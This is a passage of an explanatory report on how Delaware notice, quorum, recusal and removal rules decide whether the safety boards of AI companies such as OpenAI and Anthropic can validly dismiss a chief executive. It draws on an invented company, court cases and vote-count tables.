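# How notice, quorum and recusal rules shape whether AI lab safety boards can act

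## What safety boards are and how a small board reaches a valid decision

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have given a small group formal power over the people who run the company. The group may be a board of directors, a committee of that board or an outside trust. Its job is to protect safety, or the company's founding mission, when commercial pressure conflicts with it. In this report, "safety board" means any such group.

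A safety board can use its powers only by reaching a decision that a court would uphold. That depends on seemingly clerical rules about who must be told of a meeting, how many directors must attend, who must step aside, and how many votes carry a motion. The subject drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

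### Which bodies can remove, block or advise

OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a for-profit business. The business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Delaware's attorney general obtained that commitment before clearing the current structure, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

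Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC. Its safety board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, Class T generally carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the board of directors. Stokel-Walker puts that majority at four of seven seats. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

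Both the trust and OpenAI's nonprofit need two steps to change the operating company's chief executive. They can change the directors, who can then change the chief executive. A company's board selects and oversees the chief executive, as Anthropic noted when it first explained the trust, and stockholders elect and remove the board. At OpenAI, many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so the two steps involve many of the same people.

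The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board can require safety measures and can halt a release, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Below it, an internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The release then goes ahead unless the SSC acts, so the SSC cannot stop it without holding a valid meeting. At Anthropic, it is less clear who has the final say over a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

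Other large developers have less independent oversight. At Google DeepMind, an internal forum approves model releases and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors offers "perspectives and recommendations", according to Google's February 2026 report on responsible AI. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where only holders of Class B shares can vote Elon Musk out as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk controls those shares, Fortune (2026) reported from the company's registration statement, so a SpaceX safety board could not remove him without his own votes. Meta also has dual-class stock, but Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, writing for public pension funds in their *Letter to SpaceX*, considered SpaceX's arrangement more restrictive.

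### The order of authority

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their boards are governed by layers of rules, with the higher layer overriding the lower one where they conflict. The state's corporation statute ranks highest, followed by the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Lawyers often call this certificate the "charter", but the OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles. The bylaws rank below the certificate and set internal rules on meetings, votes, directors and officers. Under section 109(b) of the statute, reproduced by FindLaw, they may contain anything "not inconsistent with law or with the certificate of incorporation".

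Much of the statute consists of defaults that a corporation's certificate or bylaws can change within limits. For example, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets the default quorum, the number of directors who must be present for a meeting to decide anything, at a majority of the total number of directors. The certificate or the bylaws may raise that number. The bylaws may also lower it to no less than one third, unless the certificate forbids lowering it. In a nonstock corporation, which has no shareholders and is the usual form of a charity in Delaware, the certificate may set the quorum below one third. Finding a particular board's quorum therefore requires reading the statute, the certificate and the bylaws, in that order.

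A court can strike down a decision that satisfies all three requirements. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1971). On October 16, 1971, dissident stockholders of Chris-Craft notified the federal securities regulator that they planned to campaign to replace the company's management. Two days later the directors amended the bylaws to move the annual meeting from January 11 to December 8, which left the dissidents little time to campaign. Management had also resisted handing over a list of stockholders. It argued that it had complied strictly with the statute. The majority replied that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible", cancelled the December date and restored the January one. Chief Justice Wolcott dissented because he thought the dissidents had come to court too late, although they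 had sued within five days of learning about the change.

Delaware judges now describe directors' acts as "twice tested", first for legal authorization and then for equity. *An Entirely Fair Transaction Might Still Be Inequitable or Unjustified* (Faegre Drinker, 2021) quotes the phrase from a decision of that year. Boards sometimes pass the second test. *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights* (Youngwood, Waldman and Blake, 2023) describes one such case, *Coster v. UIP*. A company's two equal owners had deadlocked over the election of directors, and the board broke the deadlock by selling a one-third stake to a key executive. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale in June 2023 and merged its earlier tests into one. Under the new test, directors who interfere with an election or a contest for control must prove that they faced a real threat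 and acted from proper motives, and that their response was reasonable and neither took away nor coerced the stockholders' vote.

Both disputes concerned stockholders' votes, so they are most relevant to a body like Anthropic's trust, which acts as a stockholder. If Anthropic's directors rescheduled a meeting to keep the trust from electing directors, showing that the bylaws allowed the new date would not be enough to justify the change.

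### A decision in seven steps

Larch is an invented Delaware company with five directors. Directors vote on the board, while officers, such as the chief executive, run the company. Ames is both a director and the chief executive, Boyd chairs the board, and Cole, Diaz and Ekong hold no other post. Cole, Diaz and Ekong want a new chief executive, but Boyd does not.

Someone first has to call a meeting. Regular meetings are scheduled in advance, but Larch's next one is two months away, so the three need a special meeting, which is called for a single occasion. Larch's bylaws allow the chair or any two directors to call one, and Cole and Diaz do. If the bylaws had given that right only to the chair, Boyd could have kept the board from considering the question by not calling a meeting.

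The next step is notice. The part of the Delaware Code that opens with *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* normally requires 10 to 60 days' notice for stockholders' meetings. Section 141, on directors, sets no notice period, so each company's own documents govern. Larch's bylaws require 48 hours' notice to every director, so the secretary writes to all five. That includes Ames, who is still a director, because the bylaws make no exception for a director whose job is at stake.

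A quorum must be present at the meeting. Larch has kept the statutory default, so three of its five directors must attend. A director on a video call counts as present as long as all participants can hear one another.

The board must next settle who may vote. Each director has one vote unless the certificate gives some directors more or fewer. Ames is an interested director because Ames has a personal stake in the outcome. Section 141 does not bar directors from voting on their own jobs, but a company can add such a bar, and Larch's conflict policy requires recusal, or stepping aside. Ames may speak but must leave the room before the vote.

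A motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, not just a majority of the votes cast. With Ames outside, four directors are present, so the motion needs three votes, and Cole, Diaz and Ekong have exactly three. If Ekong abstained, the motion would fail even with two votes in favour and one against, so an abstention has the effect of a vote against. The motion would still need three votes if a court later counted Ames as present, since a majority of five is also three. The three directors cannot act by written consent instead of meeting, because the Delaware Code requires that consent to be unanimous and Ames would have to sign.

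Larch's secretary then writes the minutes. Section 142 of the statute requires every corporation to have an officer who records the proceedings of directors' meetings. Useful minutes would show when notice went out, who attended, when Ames left and how each director voted, because the three will need that evidence if Ames disputes the result.

The last possible step is a court challenge. Under section 225 of the Delaware Code, any stockholder or director, or any officer whose title to the post is in dispute, can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to rule on whether a removal was valid. Ames qualifies on two of these grounds. The court can decide who holds the office and order the company to produce its records. Ames could argue that a flaw in the call, the notice, the quorum or the vote count made the removal invalid, whatever the merits of replacing the chief executive.

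### Three kinds of removal

The vote at Larch removed Ames only from office. Ames is still a director and can vote at the next meeting. Removal from office and removal from the board are separate acts, and different people usually hold the power to do each. News reports that a chief executive has been "ousted" tend to blur this distinction.

The events of 2023 at OpenAI involved both executive jobs and board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that Altman was chief executive and a director. Greg Brockman lost his position as chair of the board but remained the company's president until he quit the same day. When the two men returned, they got back their jobs but not their board seats.

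In a stock corporation, the bylaws or the board determine how officers are appointed and removed, so the board can normally dismiss a chief executive by an ordinary vote. Only stockholders can remove a director, a rule that the Court of Chancery repeated in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), according to a note on the legal-news site Mondaq. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually do so with or without cause. But if directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the certificate provides otherwise, and if one class of stock elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's Class T stock relies on this principle of class control.

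A nonstock corporation may have members instead of stockholders, and by default those members can remove directors. The certificate of incorporation can change this default, and it can also let directors remove one another, which directors of a stock corporation cannot do.

The remaining way to get a new chief executive is to replace the directors and let the new board make the change. This is the route open to Anthropic's trust.

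| Act | Stock corporation | Nonstock corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chief executive from office | Normally the board | Normally the board or other governing body |
| Remove that person from the board | Stockholders, or the class that elected the director | Members, unless the certificate provides otherwise |
| Replace directors so that a new board can remove the chief executive | Stockholders or the relevant class, then the new board | Members, or whoever has the power under the certificate, then the new board |

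Going through the directors takes two valid decisions instead of one, and seats can be left vacant in between, because removing directors doesn't fill their seats. Unless the company's documents provide otherwise, section 223 of the Delaware Code allows the remaining directors to fill a vacancy or, if the seat belongs to a class of stock, the remaining directors whom that class elected. If a stockholder removes two directors without having replacements ready, the remaining directors may choose them instead. A chief executive with enough stock can also use this route. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2013), a chief executive whom the board had removed tried to use a majority of the votes to remove directors.

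### Why one seat matters on a small board

Now suppose Larch has no recusal rule and Ames votes. Cole, Diaz and Ekong favour removal, while Ames and Boyd oppose it. Small changes in attendance alter the result.

| Situation | Directors present | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five attend and vote | 5 | 3 | 3 | Ames is out |
| Ekong is absent, or that seat is vacant | 4 | 3 | 2 | Ames stays |
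| Ekong attends but abstains because of a conflict | 5 | 3 | 2 | Ames stays |
| Ekong and Ames are both absent | 3 | 2 | 2 | Ames is out |
| Ekong is absent, and Ames and Boyd stay away | 2 | – | – | No quorum, no decision |

The directors hold the same views in every row. In the fourth row, two of the five directors lawfully remove a chief executive. In the last, the minority wins by not attending. A board of fifteen split nine to six, the same proportion, would be much steadier because the majority could lose one or two supporters and still carry the motion.

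In October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, a vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority on the company's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but that one of the four was vacant. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's directors would therefore have lost a vote that split along those lines.

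Board committees are even smaller. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, and Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee. It had two members in late October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Delaware's default quorum for a committee is a majority of its serving members, so a two-member committee needs both. Unless Anthropic's documents set a lower number, the committee can't make decisions when either member is absent.

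## Notice: who must be told of a meeting, and of what

Larch's secretary told all five directors when and where to meet. The bylaws did not require the message to mention a vote on Ames's job, and Cole, Diaz and Ekong might well have preferred to leave it out. Whether they could safely do so depends on the kind of meeting and on what else they told Ames.

### The default rules

A Delaware board does not have to give directors notice of a regular meeting, because they already know the date. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al*, Justice Jacobs (2014) concluded for the Delaware Supreme Court that because directors have no right to notice of a regular meeting, they have no right to notice of its agenda. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, a board can dismiss the chief executive at a regular meeting without mentioning the subject beforehand.

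A special meeting held without notice to every director is unlawful. The Court of Chancery held this in *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph* (1915), and judges still cite the decision. In *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant* (1998), a board voted to end an agreement with a large stockholder and deliberately did not tell the director affiliated with that stockholder about the meeting. The court refused to uphold the vote.

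The bylaws set the notice period and are also the first place to look for what the notice must contain. The Delaware Code requires the notice of a special stockholders' meeting to state the meeting's purpose, but it has no such rule for directors' meetings. If Anthropic's trust wanted to remove a director at a special stockholders' meeting, the notice would have to state that purpose, but the Code would not require a board to state in its notice that it planned to dismiss its chief executive.

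Directors cannot avoid the notice rules by calling a meeting regular. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, Vice Chancellor Will (2025) interpreted bylaws that set regular meetings at times "determined by the Board". That wording implied a standing schedule or a formal decision by the whole board, so a meeting that the president had called by email was special. Postponing a regular meeting does not necessarily make it special, however. The courts treated the meeting at which Allegro's board dismissed Klaassen as regular, even though the board had postponed it twice, from October 18 to October 25 and then to November 1.

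California gives its charities less freedom over timing. Section 5211 of the state's Corporations Code applies to what the state calls nonprofit public benefit corporations, which are charities, not PBCs. Their boards can hold regular meetings without notice if the bylaws or the board have fixed the time and place. A special meeting requires four days' notice by first-class mail, or 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or by electronic means, and the bylaws cannot eliminate notice altogether. The notice does not have to state the meeting's purpose, so directors may not know what to prepare for. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, but Delaware's rules govern their board meetings.

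If only the chair or the president can call a special meeting and refuses to, a meeting called by another director may still be valid. In *Hockessin Community Center v. Swift* (2012), a director asked the president to call a special meeting. The president did not act, so the director called one without having that power under the bylaws. The Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the meeting because all the directors had known about it and could attend, and because the president's inaction would otherwise have become "a veto over Board action". A board that relies on this precedent may have to defend its meeting in court, so a bylaw like Larch's, which lets any two directors call a special meeting, is much safer.

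### Waiver

Directors can waive their right to notice. Under section 229 of the Delaware Code, a signed or electronic waiver counts as notice, whether given before or after the meeting, and it normally need not describe the meeting's business. Attending the meeting also waives notice, unless the director attends expressly to object at the start that the meeting was not lawfully called.

Suppose Larch's secretary had forgotten to send Ames notice of the meeting, but Ames heard about it from Boyd and joined by video. If Ames sat through the financial report and objected to the missing notice only when the vote on the chief executive came up, the objection would come too late. In Washington, D.C., even a timely objection doesn't count if the director then votes for, or assents to, what the board decides at the meeting (Code of the District of Columbia, *Waiver of notice*).

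A director's attendance is less likely to excuse a dishonest notice. In *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems* (2007), a chief executive attended a special meeting where the other directors planned to dismiss him. The Court of Chancery held the removal ineffective, partly because the others had tricked him into attending by hiding their plan.

### Silence at a regular meeting: Klaassen v. Allegro

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Dallas company that makes software for energy traders, in 1984 and was its chief executive until 2012. In late 2007 and early 2008, two investment funds paid $40 million for preferred stock. From 2010 the board had five members: Klaassen, who still held most of the common stock; Michael Pehl and Robert Forlenza, who represented the investors; and two outside directors, George Simpkins and Raymond Hood.

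Allegro projected revenue of $85 million for 2010 but took in less than $35 million. A chief operating officer resigned after ten months, citing difficulty working with Klaassen, and the chief marketing officer later left over Klaassen's leadership style. Klaassen offered to buy the investors out for $60 million, but they were asking for $80 million, down from $92 million.

Klaassen had reason to expect his dismissal. In the summer of 2012, Hood told him that three directors' votes could remove him. In September, Hood and Simpkins both warned him that his job was in danger. He twice checked with lawyers that the board had the power to remove him. But he did not know that by mid-October the other four directors had agreed to replace him at the regular meeting on November 1.

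The four held two conference calls to prepare, and a law firm drafted the resolution. They discussed whether to warn Klaassen and decided not to. Forlenza testified that they did not want "an irate CEO with access to code, with access to cash" and, above all, with access to employees he could turn against the change.

Before the meeting, Hood emailed Klaassen to ask whether the company's general counsel could attend to discuss the investors' shares. Hood later admitted that this was a ruse. The directors needed the general counsel there to carry out the dismissal. Near the end of the meeting, the four asked Klaassen and the other managers to leave so they could hold an executive session. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, such sessions were "a normal occurrence" at Allegro. About fifteen minutes later, the directors told the general counsel and the chief financial officer to secure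 the bank accounts and intellectual property. Then they called Klaassen back in. All four voted to remove him and make Hood interim chief executive, and Klaassen abstained.

Klaassen sued seven months later. The Supreme Court rejected his claim that he was entitled to notice of the vote, because the meeting was regular and nothing in Allegro's bylaws changed the default rule. He also argued that the four directors' earlier calls had been special meetings held without him. The court answered that the directors had discussed and prepared the dismissal on those calls but took no official action until November 1. A majority can therefore plan a removal in private, as long as it makes the decision at a proper meeting.

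The court did not decide whether Hood's email, or the allegedly false reasons for postponing the meeting, could have undone the vote. Klaassen had helped Hood settle in and had signed a document that treated Hood as chief executive, so the court held that he had accepted his removal. Jacobs added that Delaware courts "do not approve the use of deception" in running a corporation. The decision's protection for directors who stay silent before a regular meeting does not extend to lying about the meeting.

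### A misleading agenda: the Altumind case

Altumind, a private company that provides back-office and IT services, had five directors, all stockholders. Bhargava Ghatty was president and co-chief executive. Rajesh Mudili was the other co-chief executive and the treasurer, and only he could sign for the company's bank account. Alireza Naderi ran global sales. The other two directors, Suryanarayana Raju Mudunuru and Praveen Kotagiri, sided with Ghatty.

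In February 2025 Ghatty proposed the first board meeting in the company's three-year history. On March 7 he emailed an agenda for a meeting on March 20. The agenda covered financial records, alleged unauthorized transactions and a plan to require two signatures for payments. It also proposed "recognition and role expansion" for Naderi, whom Ghatty suggested making chief revenue officer with better pay. Ghatty wrote that the notice was not an accusation of wrongdoing.

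On March 13, Naderi accused Ghatty of self-dealing and threatened to seek the company's dissolution unless Ghatty accepted an offer for his shares that day. On March 19, Naderi wrote that he and Mudili were too busy to attend the meeting. Ghatty offered a video link on request and said he was willing to schedule another meeting, but according to the plaintiffs, the three went ahead the next day. The court saw no minutes. Resolutions dated April 8 stated that Mudili and Naderi had ceased to be officers as of March 20.

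The removals formally complied with Altumind's bylaws, which allowed a majority of the board to remove officers at any time. The three directors were a majority of the five-member board. The president could call a special meeting on three days' notice, and Ghatty had given a month. Mudili and Naderi pointed to a bylaw that required a notice to state the meeting's purpose, but that bylaw applied only to stockholders' meetings.

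Will accepted all this but ruled for Mudili and Naderi in October 2025, citing the principle from *Schnell* that a lawful act can be inequitable. The agenda had left out the vote on their removal and suggested that one of them was about to get a bigger job. Even if Ghatty was sincere on March 7, the notice no longer matched the three directors' intentions after the quarrel, and they went ahead without correcting it.

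Ghatty's side argued that the agenda had at least raised problems with Mudili's performance as treasurer. Will replied that reviewing an officer's performance is fundamentally different from voting to remove the officer, and that fair notice required at least some indication that a removal vote would take place. The offer of a video link did not help, because it would not have restored the chance Mudili and Naderi had lost to prepare a response, consult a lawyer and try to persuade their colleagues.

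Seven months after the meeting, both men still held their posts. Under the bylaws, Ghatty could have sent a new notice on March 14 that named the removals and called a meeting for three days later, where the same three directors could have won the vote again.

### Does it matter whether the target could have blocked the vote?

The Altumind majority also argued that a warning would have made no difference, because two directors could not outvote three. Several older decisions seemed to support this argument. In most of them, the person who was not told could have used a warning to defeat the plan.

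| Case | What happened | Court of Chancery's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon* (1972) | A director refused two registered letters announcing a special meeting, but stayed away because the chairman had told him it would be postponed. | The refusal was no excuse, but the chairman's statement made the meeting's decisions void. |
| *Koch v. Stearn* (1992) | A board removed its chief executive at a special meeting whose agenda did not mention removal. He held most of the common stock and could have changed the board first. | The removal was void. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling because he had resigned and the case was moot. |
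| *VGS v. Castiel* (2000) | Two of a limited liability company's three managers signed a merger that cost its 75% owner control. With a warning, he could have removed one of them. | The merger was invalid. |
| *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) | At a special meeting, directors issued stock that ended the chief executive's voting control, then removed him. With a warning, he could have removed them. | The directors' actions "must be undone". |

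The deciding fact in *Schroder* was a false statement that kept an opponent away. In the three later cases, the courts gave weight to the target's power to change who was in charge. Klaassen wanted the court to derive from those cases a general right to advance notice for any officer who sat on the board and could change its membership.

The trial judge in his case, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, doubted that any such right should exist. Laster reasoned in a November 2013 opinion, summarized in *Appeal of Chancery Ruling on Ouster of CEO by Board* (2013), that the right would create a "super-director" whose personal powers overrode the board's. Hiring and firing the chief executive is among a board's most important tasks. Directors also owe their duties to the corporation and the stockholders as a whole, so a loyal board has no general obligation to protect one large stockholder's position.

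The Delaware Supreme Court's *Optimiscorp, et al. v. Waite, et al* (2016) took a different approach. Alan Morelli, OptimisCorp's chief executive, had a contractual power to appoint most of its directors. Some directors, apparently after concealing their plan, called a special meeting and stripped him of that power there. A court order restored him as chief executive five weeks after his removal, and the two sides agreed to a judgment that cancelled the change. When Morelli's side later sought damages, the trial judge dismissed his complaint about notice as another "super-director" theory.

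The justices thought this label hid the real question, "whether all directors are entitled to fair and non-misleading notice" of a special meeting's agenda. They disliked the idea that "cliques of the board may confer and sandbag a fellow director", however many shares that director owned. But they refused damages because Morelli's side had not proved any further loss. They left the law of notice to later cases.

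In Altumind, one of those later cases, Will read the 2016 order as implicitly rejecting the argument about blocking power. On that reading, Mudili and Naderi had the same claim to fair notice as a controlling stockholder. Keith Walter, a Delaware lawyer, likewise concludes in a summary of the decision that fair notice exists to support informed deliberation, whether or not the dissenting directors can stop the vote.

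This matters for a nonprofit safety board because a chief executive who sits on it has no shares with which to replace the other directors. The reasoning in *Koch* would therefore usually give the chief executive no right to a warning, but the Altumind ruling gives them one, at least before a special meeting.

The ruling is a limited precedent because it comes from a trial court and builds on remarks that the Supreme Court did not need for its own result. The false hint of a promotion also made *Altumind* an easy case, so a notice with no agenda at all might fare better, though it would still be risky. *Terminating the CEO* (2014), a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, treats *Klaassen* as strongly implying that directors must have advance notice of the specific business at a special meeting, though the firm acknowledged that this was not part of the holding.

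A false statement is riskier than silence at either kind of meeting, especially if it changes what the target does. Hood's email did not affect Klaassen's attendance, because he would have led the regular meeting anyway, but the chairman's statement in *Schroder* kept a director at home. Cleary Gottlieb observed that the temptation to use minor deceptions when dismissing a chief executive is often strong, and warned that giving in can have real consequences.

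### The case for surprise and the case against it

Advance notice gives a leader time to resist removal. Klaassen claimed that the other directors kept quiet because they feared he would change the board, and he had some power to do so. In June 2013 he used his stockholder votes to remove Simpkins as a director and elect a new director, and the trial court upheld both steps. If he had received notice in October 2012, he might have tried this before the vote on his job.

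Support from employees can give an executive more power than stock does. Arthur T. Demoulas ran Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain that he owned with his three sisters and a family trust. When an earlier board dismissed him in 2014, employees walked out and customers boycotted the chain, which nearly bankrupted it, and he came back as chief executive. In the spring of 2025, three outside directors heard that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They hired lawyers and public relations firms without telling Bill Shea, a fellow director they expected to alert Demoulas.

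At a board meeting on May 16, the three formed an executive committee made up of themselves and gave it the board's full powers. Shea objected that the committee seemed designed to keep information from him and Demoulas. The committee suspended Demoulas with pay, and the full board ratified the suspension on May 30. In September, after an investigation and a failed mediation, the remaining directors dismissed Demoulas at a meeting they had invited him to.

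Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) upheld both the suspension and the dismissal in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. Directors may use a committee to keep a colleague out of a discussion if they rationally believe that the colleague would pass on information to the company's detriment, and they don't have to prove that they were right. Laster added that a director shut out for a long time by a committee with the board's full powers might have a strong claim. Demoulas had no seat on the board, so he argued instead that Shea and another director had been treated unfairly, and that argument also failed.

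But a board also benefits from hearing everyone before it decides. The 1915 *Lippman* decision recognized each director's right to consult the others and be heard. At Allegro, the four directors had already settled the dismissal among themselves, so they did not debate it in their executive session, and nobody put Klaassen's case. That may have mattered little, since they had argued with him about the company's performance for months. It could matter more for a safety board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it, because the executive's answer might change the board's mind or reveal how staff and investors would react.

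The justices in *OptimisCorp* also thought the danger of warning a leader was easy to exaggerate. A forewarned leader might install new directors, but those directors would owe duties to the company and its stockholders, and they would probably face a lawsuit if they acted disloyally to please the person who appointed them. The threat of a lawsuit works best when a court can act before the damage is done, and it would not have prevented a walkout at Market Basket.

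Being open about a special meeting delays the board by the notice period in the bylaws, which was three days at Altumind and would be 48 hours at Larch. Concealment can undo the decision. Directors who think even two days are too dangerous would do better to wait for a regular meeting, or to limit the leader's access before deciding on dismissal, as the Market Basket directors did.

### When management leaves the board in the dark

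The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, is a New York nonprofit that had 76 board members in 2021. In August 2020, New York's attorney general sued to dissolve it, alleging that its leaders had misused its money. On January 7, 2021, the board approved a new employment agreement for Wayne LaPierre, who ran the organization. Among other things, the agreement gave him the power to reorganize or restructure the association's affairs.

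Eight days later LaPierre used that power to put the NRA into bankruptcy in Texas. Most of the directors had not known a filing was under consideration, and neither had the chief financial officer or the general counsel.

Judge Harlin Hale, of the federal bankruptcy court in Dallas, dismissed the case on May 11, 2021. He found that the NRA had not filed in good faith, because it wanted to gain an unfair advantage in the New York lawsuit and escape the state's regulators. Hale also called the exclusion of so many people from the decision "nothing less than shocking", though the lack of notice was not the ground for dismissal.

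The NRA's directors met and voted on the document that LaPierre later used, but they did not know what he planned to do with it. A safety board could make the same mistake by approving a routine delegation of authority that lets management take a step the board would have wanted to stop. Notice of the meeting would not help the directors unless they also learned what the resolution would allow.

### Drafting choices that lower the risk

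A safety board can deal with much of this in advance, most usefully by formally voting to fix a calendar of frequent regular meetings, each with an executive session. The directors can then discuss the chief executive in private without arousing suspicion, and they can vote on a dismissal without announcing it beforehand. Altumind had no such calendar, so its first meeting had to be a special one. If Larch had held regular monthly meetings, Cole, Diaz and Ekong might not have needed a special meeting.

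Bylaws can allow short notice by email for urgent business. A bylaw saying that the notice need not state the meeting's purpose would remove one technical objection, but it probably would not make a misleading agenda acceptable, since Altumind's notice also complied with the bylaws. Requiring a stated purpose creates a different risk. In the *Klaassen* trial opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery suggested that breaking a mandatory notice bylaw makes a decision void, while unfair notice only makes it voidable, meaning that it stands unless a court sets it aside. The Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected that distinction.

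The agenda for a special meeting that will consider a removal can use neutral words, such as "the position of the chief executive, including possible removal". That gives the indication that Will required without setting out the evidence or the directors' views. If the directors plan the removal after sending the agenda, they need to send a corrected one and wait the full notice period again.

A company can also keep the chief executive off the safety board. The right to notice of a board meeting belongs to directors, so a chief executive without a seat doesn't have it, though an ally on the board still does. Without the chief executive regularly present, the board would have to get its information in other ways. The NRA case suggests one way, which is a bylaw listing the decisions that management cannot take until the board has voted specifically on each.

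## Quorum: how many directors must be present

Proper notice gives directors the chance to attend, but the board cannot make decisions unless enough of them do. Larch needs three of its five directors present. If only Cole and Diaz join the call, they can discuss Ames but cannot dismiss anyone. The rule prevents a few directors from acting for the whole board, but it can also let a few directors block a decision by staying away.

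### What a company can change

As of August 2026, section 141(b) of the Delaware Code lets a company raise its quorum or lower it to as little as one third. A higher quorum makes it harder for a small group to make a surprise decision, but easier for directors to obstruct the board. If Larch required four directors instead of three, Ames and Boyd could prevent any decision by not attending.

Section 141(j) lets a nonstock corporation's certificate set a still lower quorum, so a charity with nine directors could let two of them, or even one, hold a valid meeting. The bylaws alone cannot set a quorum that low.

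The certificate, the bylaws or a board resolution can raise a committee's default quorum, or lower it to as little as one third of the serving members. Unless the certificate or bylaws prevent it, a board could therefore pass a resolution requiring every member of its safety committee to attend, which would let a single absence stop the committee from acting.

### The fewest votes that can bind a board

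By default, a majority of the board must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. For a board with n directors and no vacancies, the default quorum is q = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. If exactly q directors attend, as few as ⌊q/2⌋ + 1 can make a decision, unless the company's documents require a larger majority.

With six directors, the quorum q is 4, so at least four directors must be present, and three of those four can decide. The last two columns of the table show the result if the bylaws lower the quorum as far as Delaware law allows.

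| Directors | Default quorum | Fewest votes that can decide | Lowest quorum by bylaw | Fewest votes at that quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Three directors can bind a board of nine, although the other six may disagree. On a board of four or five, lowering the quorum removes the need for a third director to attend, but a decision still takes two votes.

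These minimums apply when attendance is as low as the rules permit, and each extra director present can raise the number of votes required. Suppose a board of six splits evenly over dismissing the chief executive. The three opponents can block the motion by all attending, because it then needs four votes, or by all staying away, because the meeting then lacks a quorum. If only one or two of them attend, even to argue against the motion, there is a quorum and the three supporters can pass it.

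### Vacant seats

When a board has vacancies, "a majority of the directors" could mean a majority of the seats or of the people in them. Delaware's default rule counts the seats. Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, quoted an earlier Delaware Supreme Court decision in which the court read "total number of directors" as referring to "directorships, not directors actually in office".

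A company can choose in its bylaws whether a quorum is a majority of authorized seats or of directors in office. A board with nine authorized seats and six directors in office needs five present under the seat-based rule, but only four if the quorum is based on directors in office. The gap widens as more directors leave.

| Directors in office, out of nine seats | Quorum based on seats | Fewest votes | Quorum based on directors in office | Fewest votes |
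|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Out of reach | – | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Out of reach | – | 2, or 3 in a stock corporation | 2 |

Under the seat-based rule, a nine-seat board with four directors left can do nothing except fill its vacancies. Under the other rule it keeps working, but two people can exercise the whole board's powers. Delaware's one-third minimum limits this slightly for stock corporations. One third of nine seats is three, so if only three directors remained, all three would have to attend, even though two are a majority.

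Vacancies also make it easier to block a meeting. When all nine seats are filled, five directors must stay away to prevent a quorum. When only six are filled, two absences are enough if the quorum is based on total seats, or three if it is based on filled seats.

Adding seats without filling them has the same effect. In *Belle Isle v. MacBean* (1946), which Laster discussed, stockholders had enlarged a board from seven seats to ten, but nobody had filled the new seats. Five years later, four of the seven directors met and issued 75,000 shares. The Court of Chancery held the issuance invalid because four was a majority of seven but not of ten. Someone with the power to add seats to a safety board could use it to prevent a quorum.

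OpenAI's nonprofit originally set its quorum at a majority of the directors "then in office", so a wave of resignations would have lowered the quorum instead of leaving the board unable to act. The rule appears in the nonprofit's January 2016 bylaws, which are included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. The bylaws allowed between one and seven seats. But the original certificate had no quorum rule of its own, so Delaware's one-third minimum still applied. With seven authorized seats, at least three directors had to attend.

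### One director on a board of three

George Farley was an accountant on the board of Applied Energetics, an Arizona defence-technology company that had lost its government contracts and suspended its business. By early 2016, he and John Levy were the only directors left on its three-seat board. Levy, who wanted to close the company, resigned on February 10. Farley wanted to revive it and asked seven people to join the board, but all declined.

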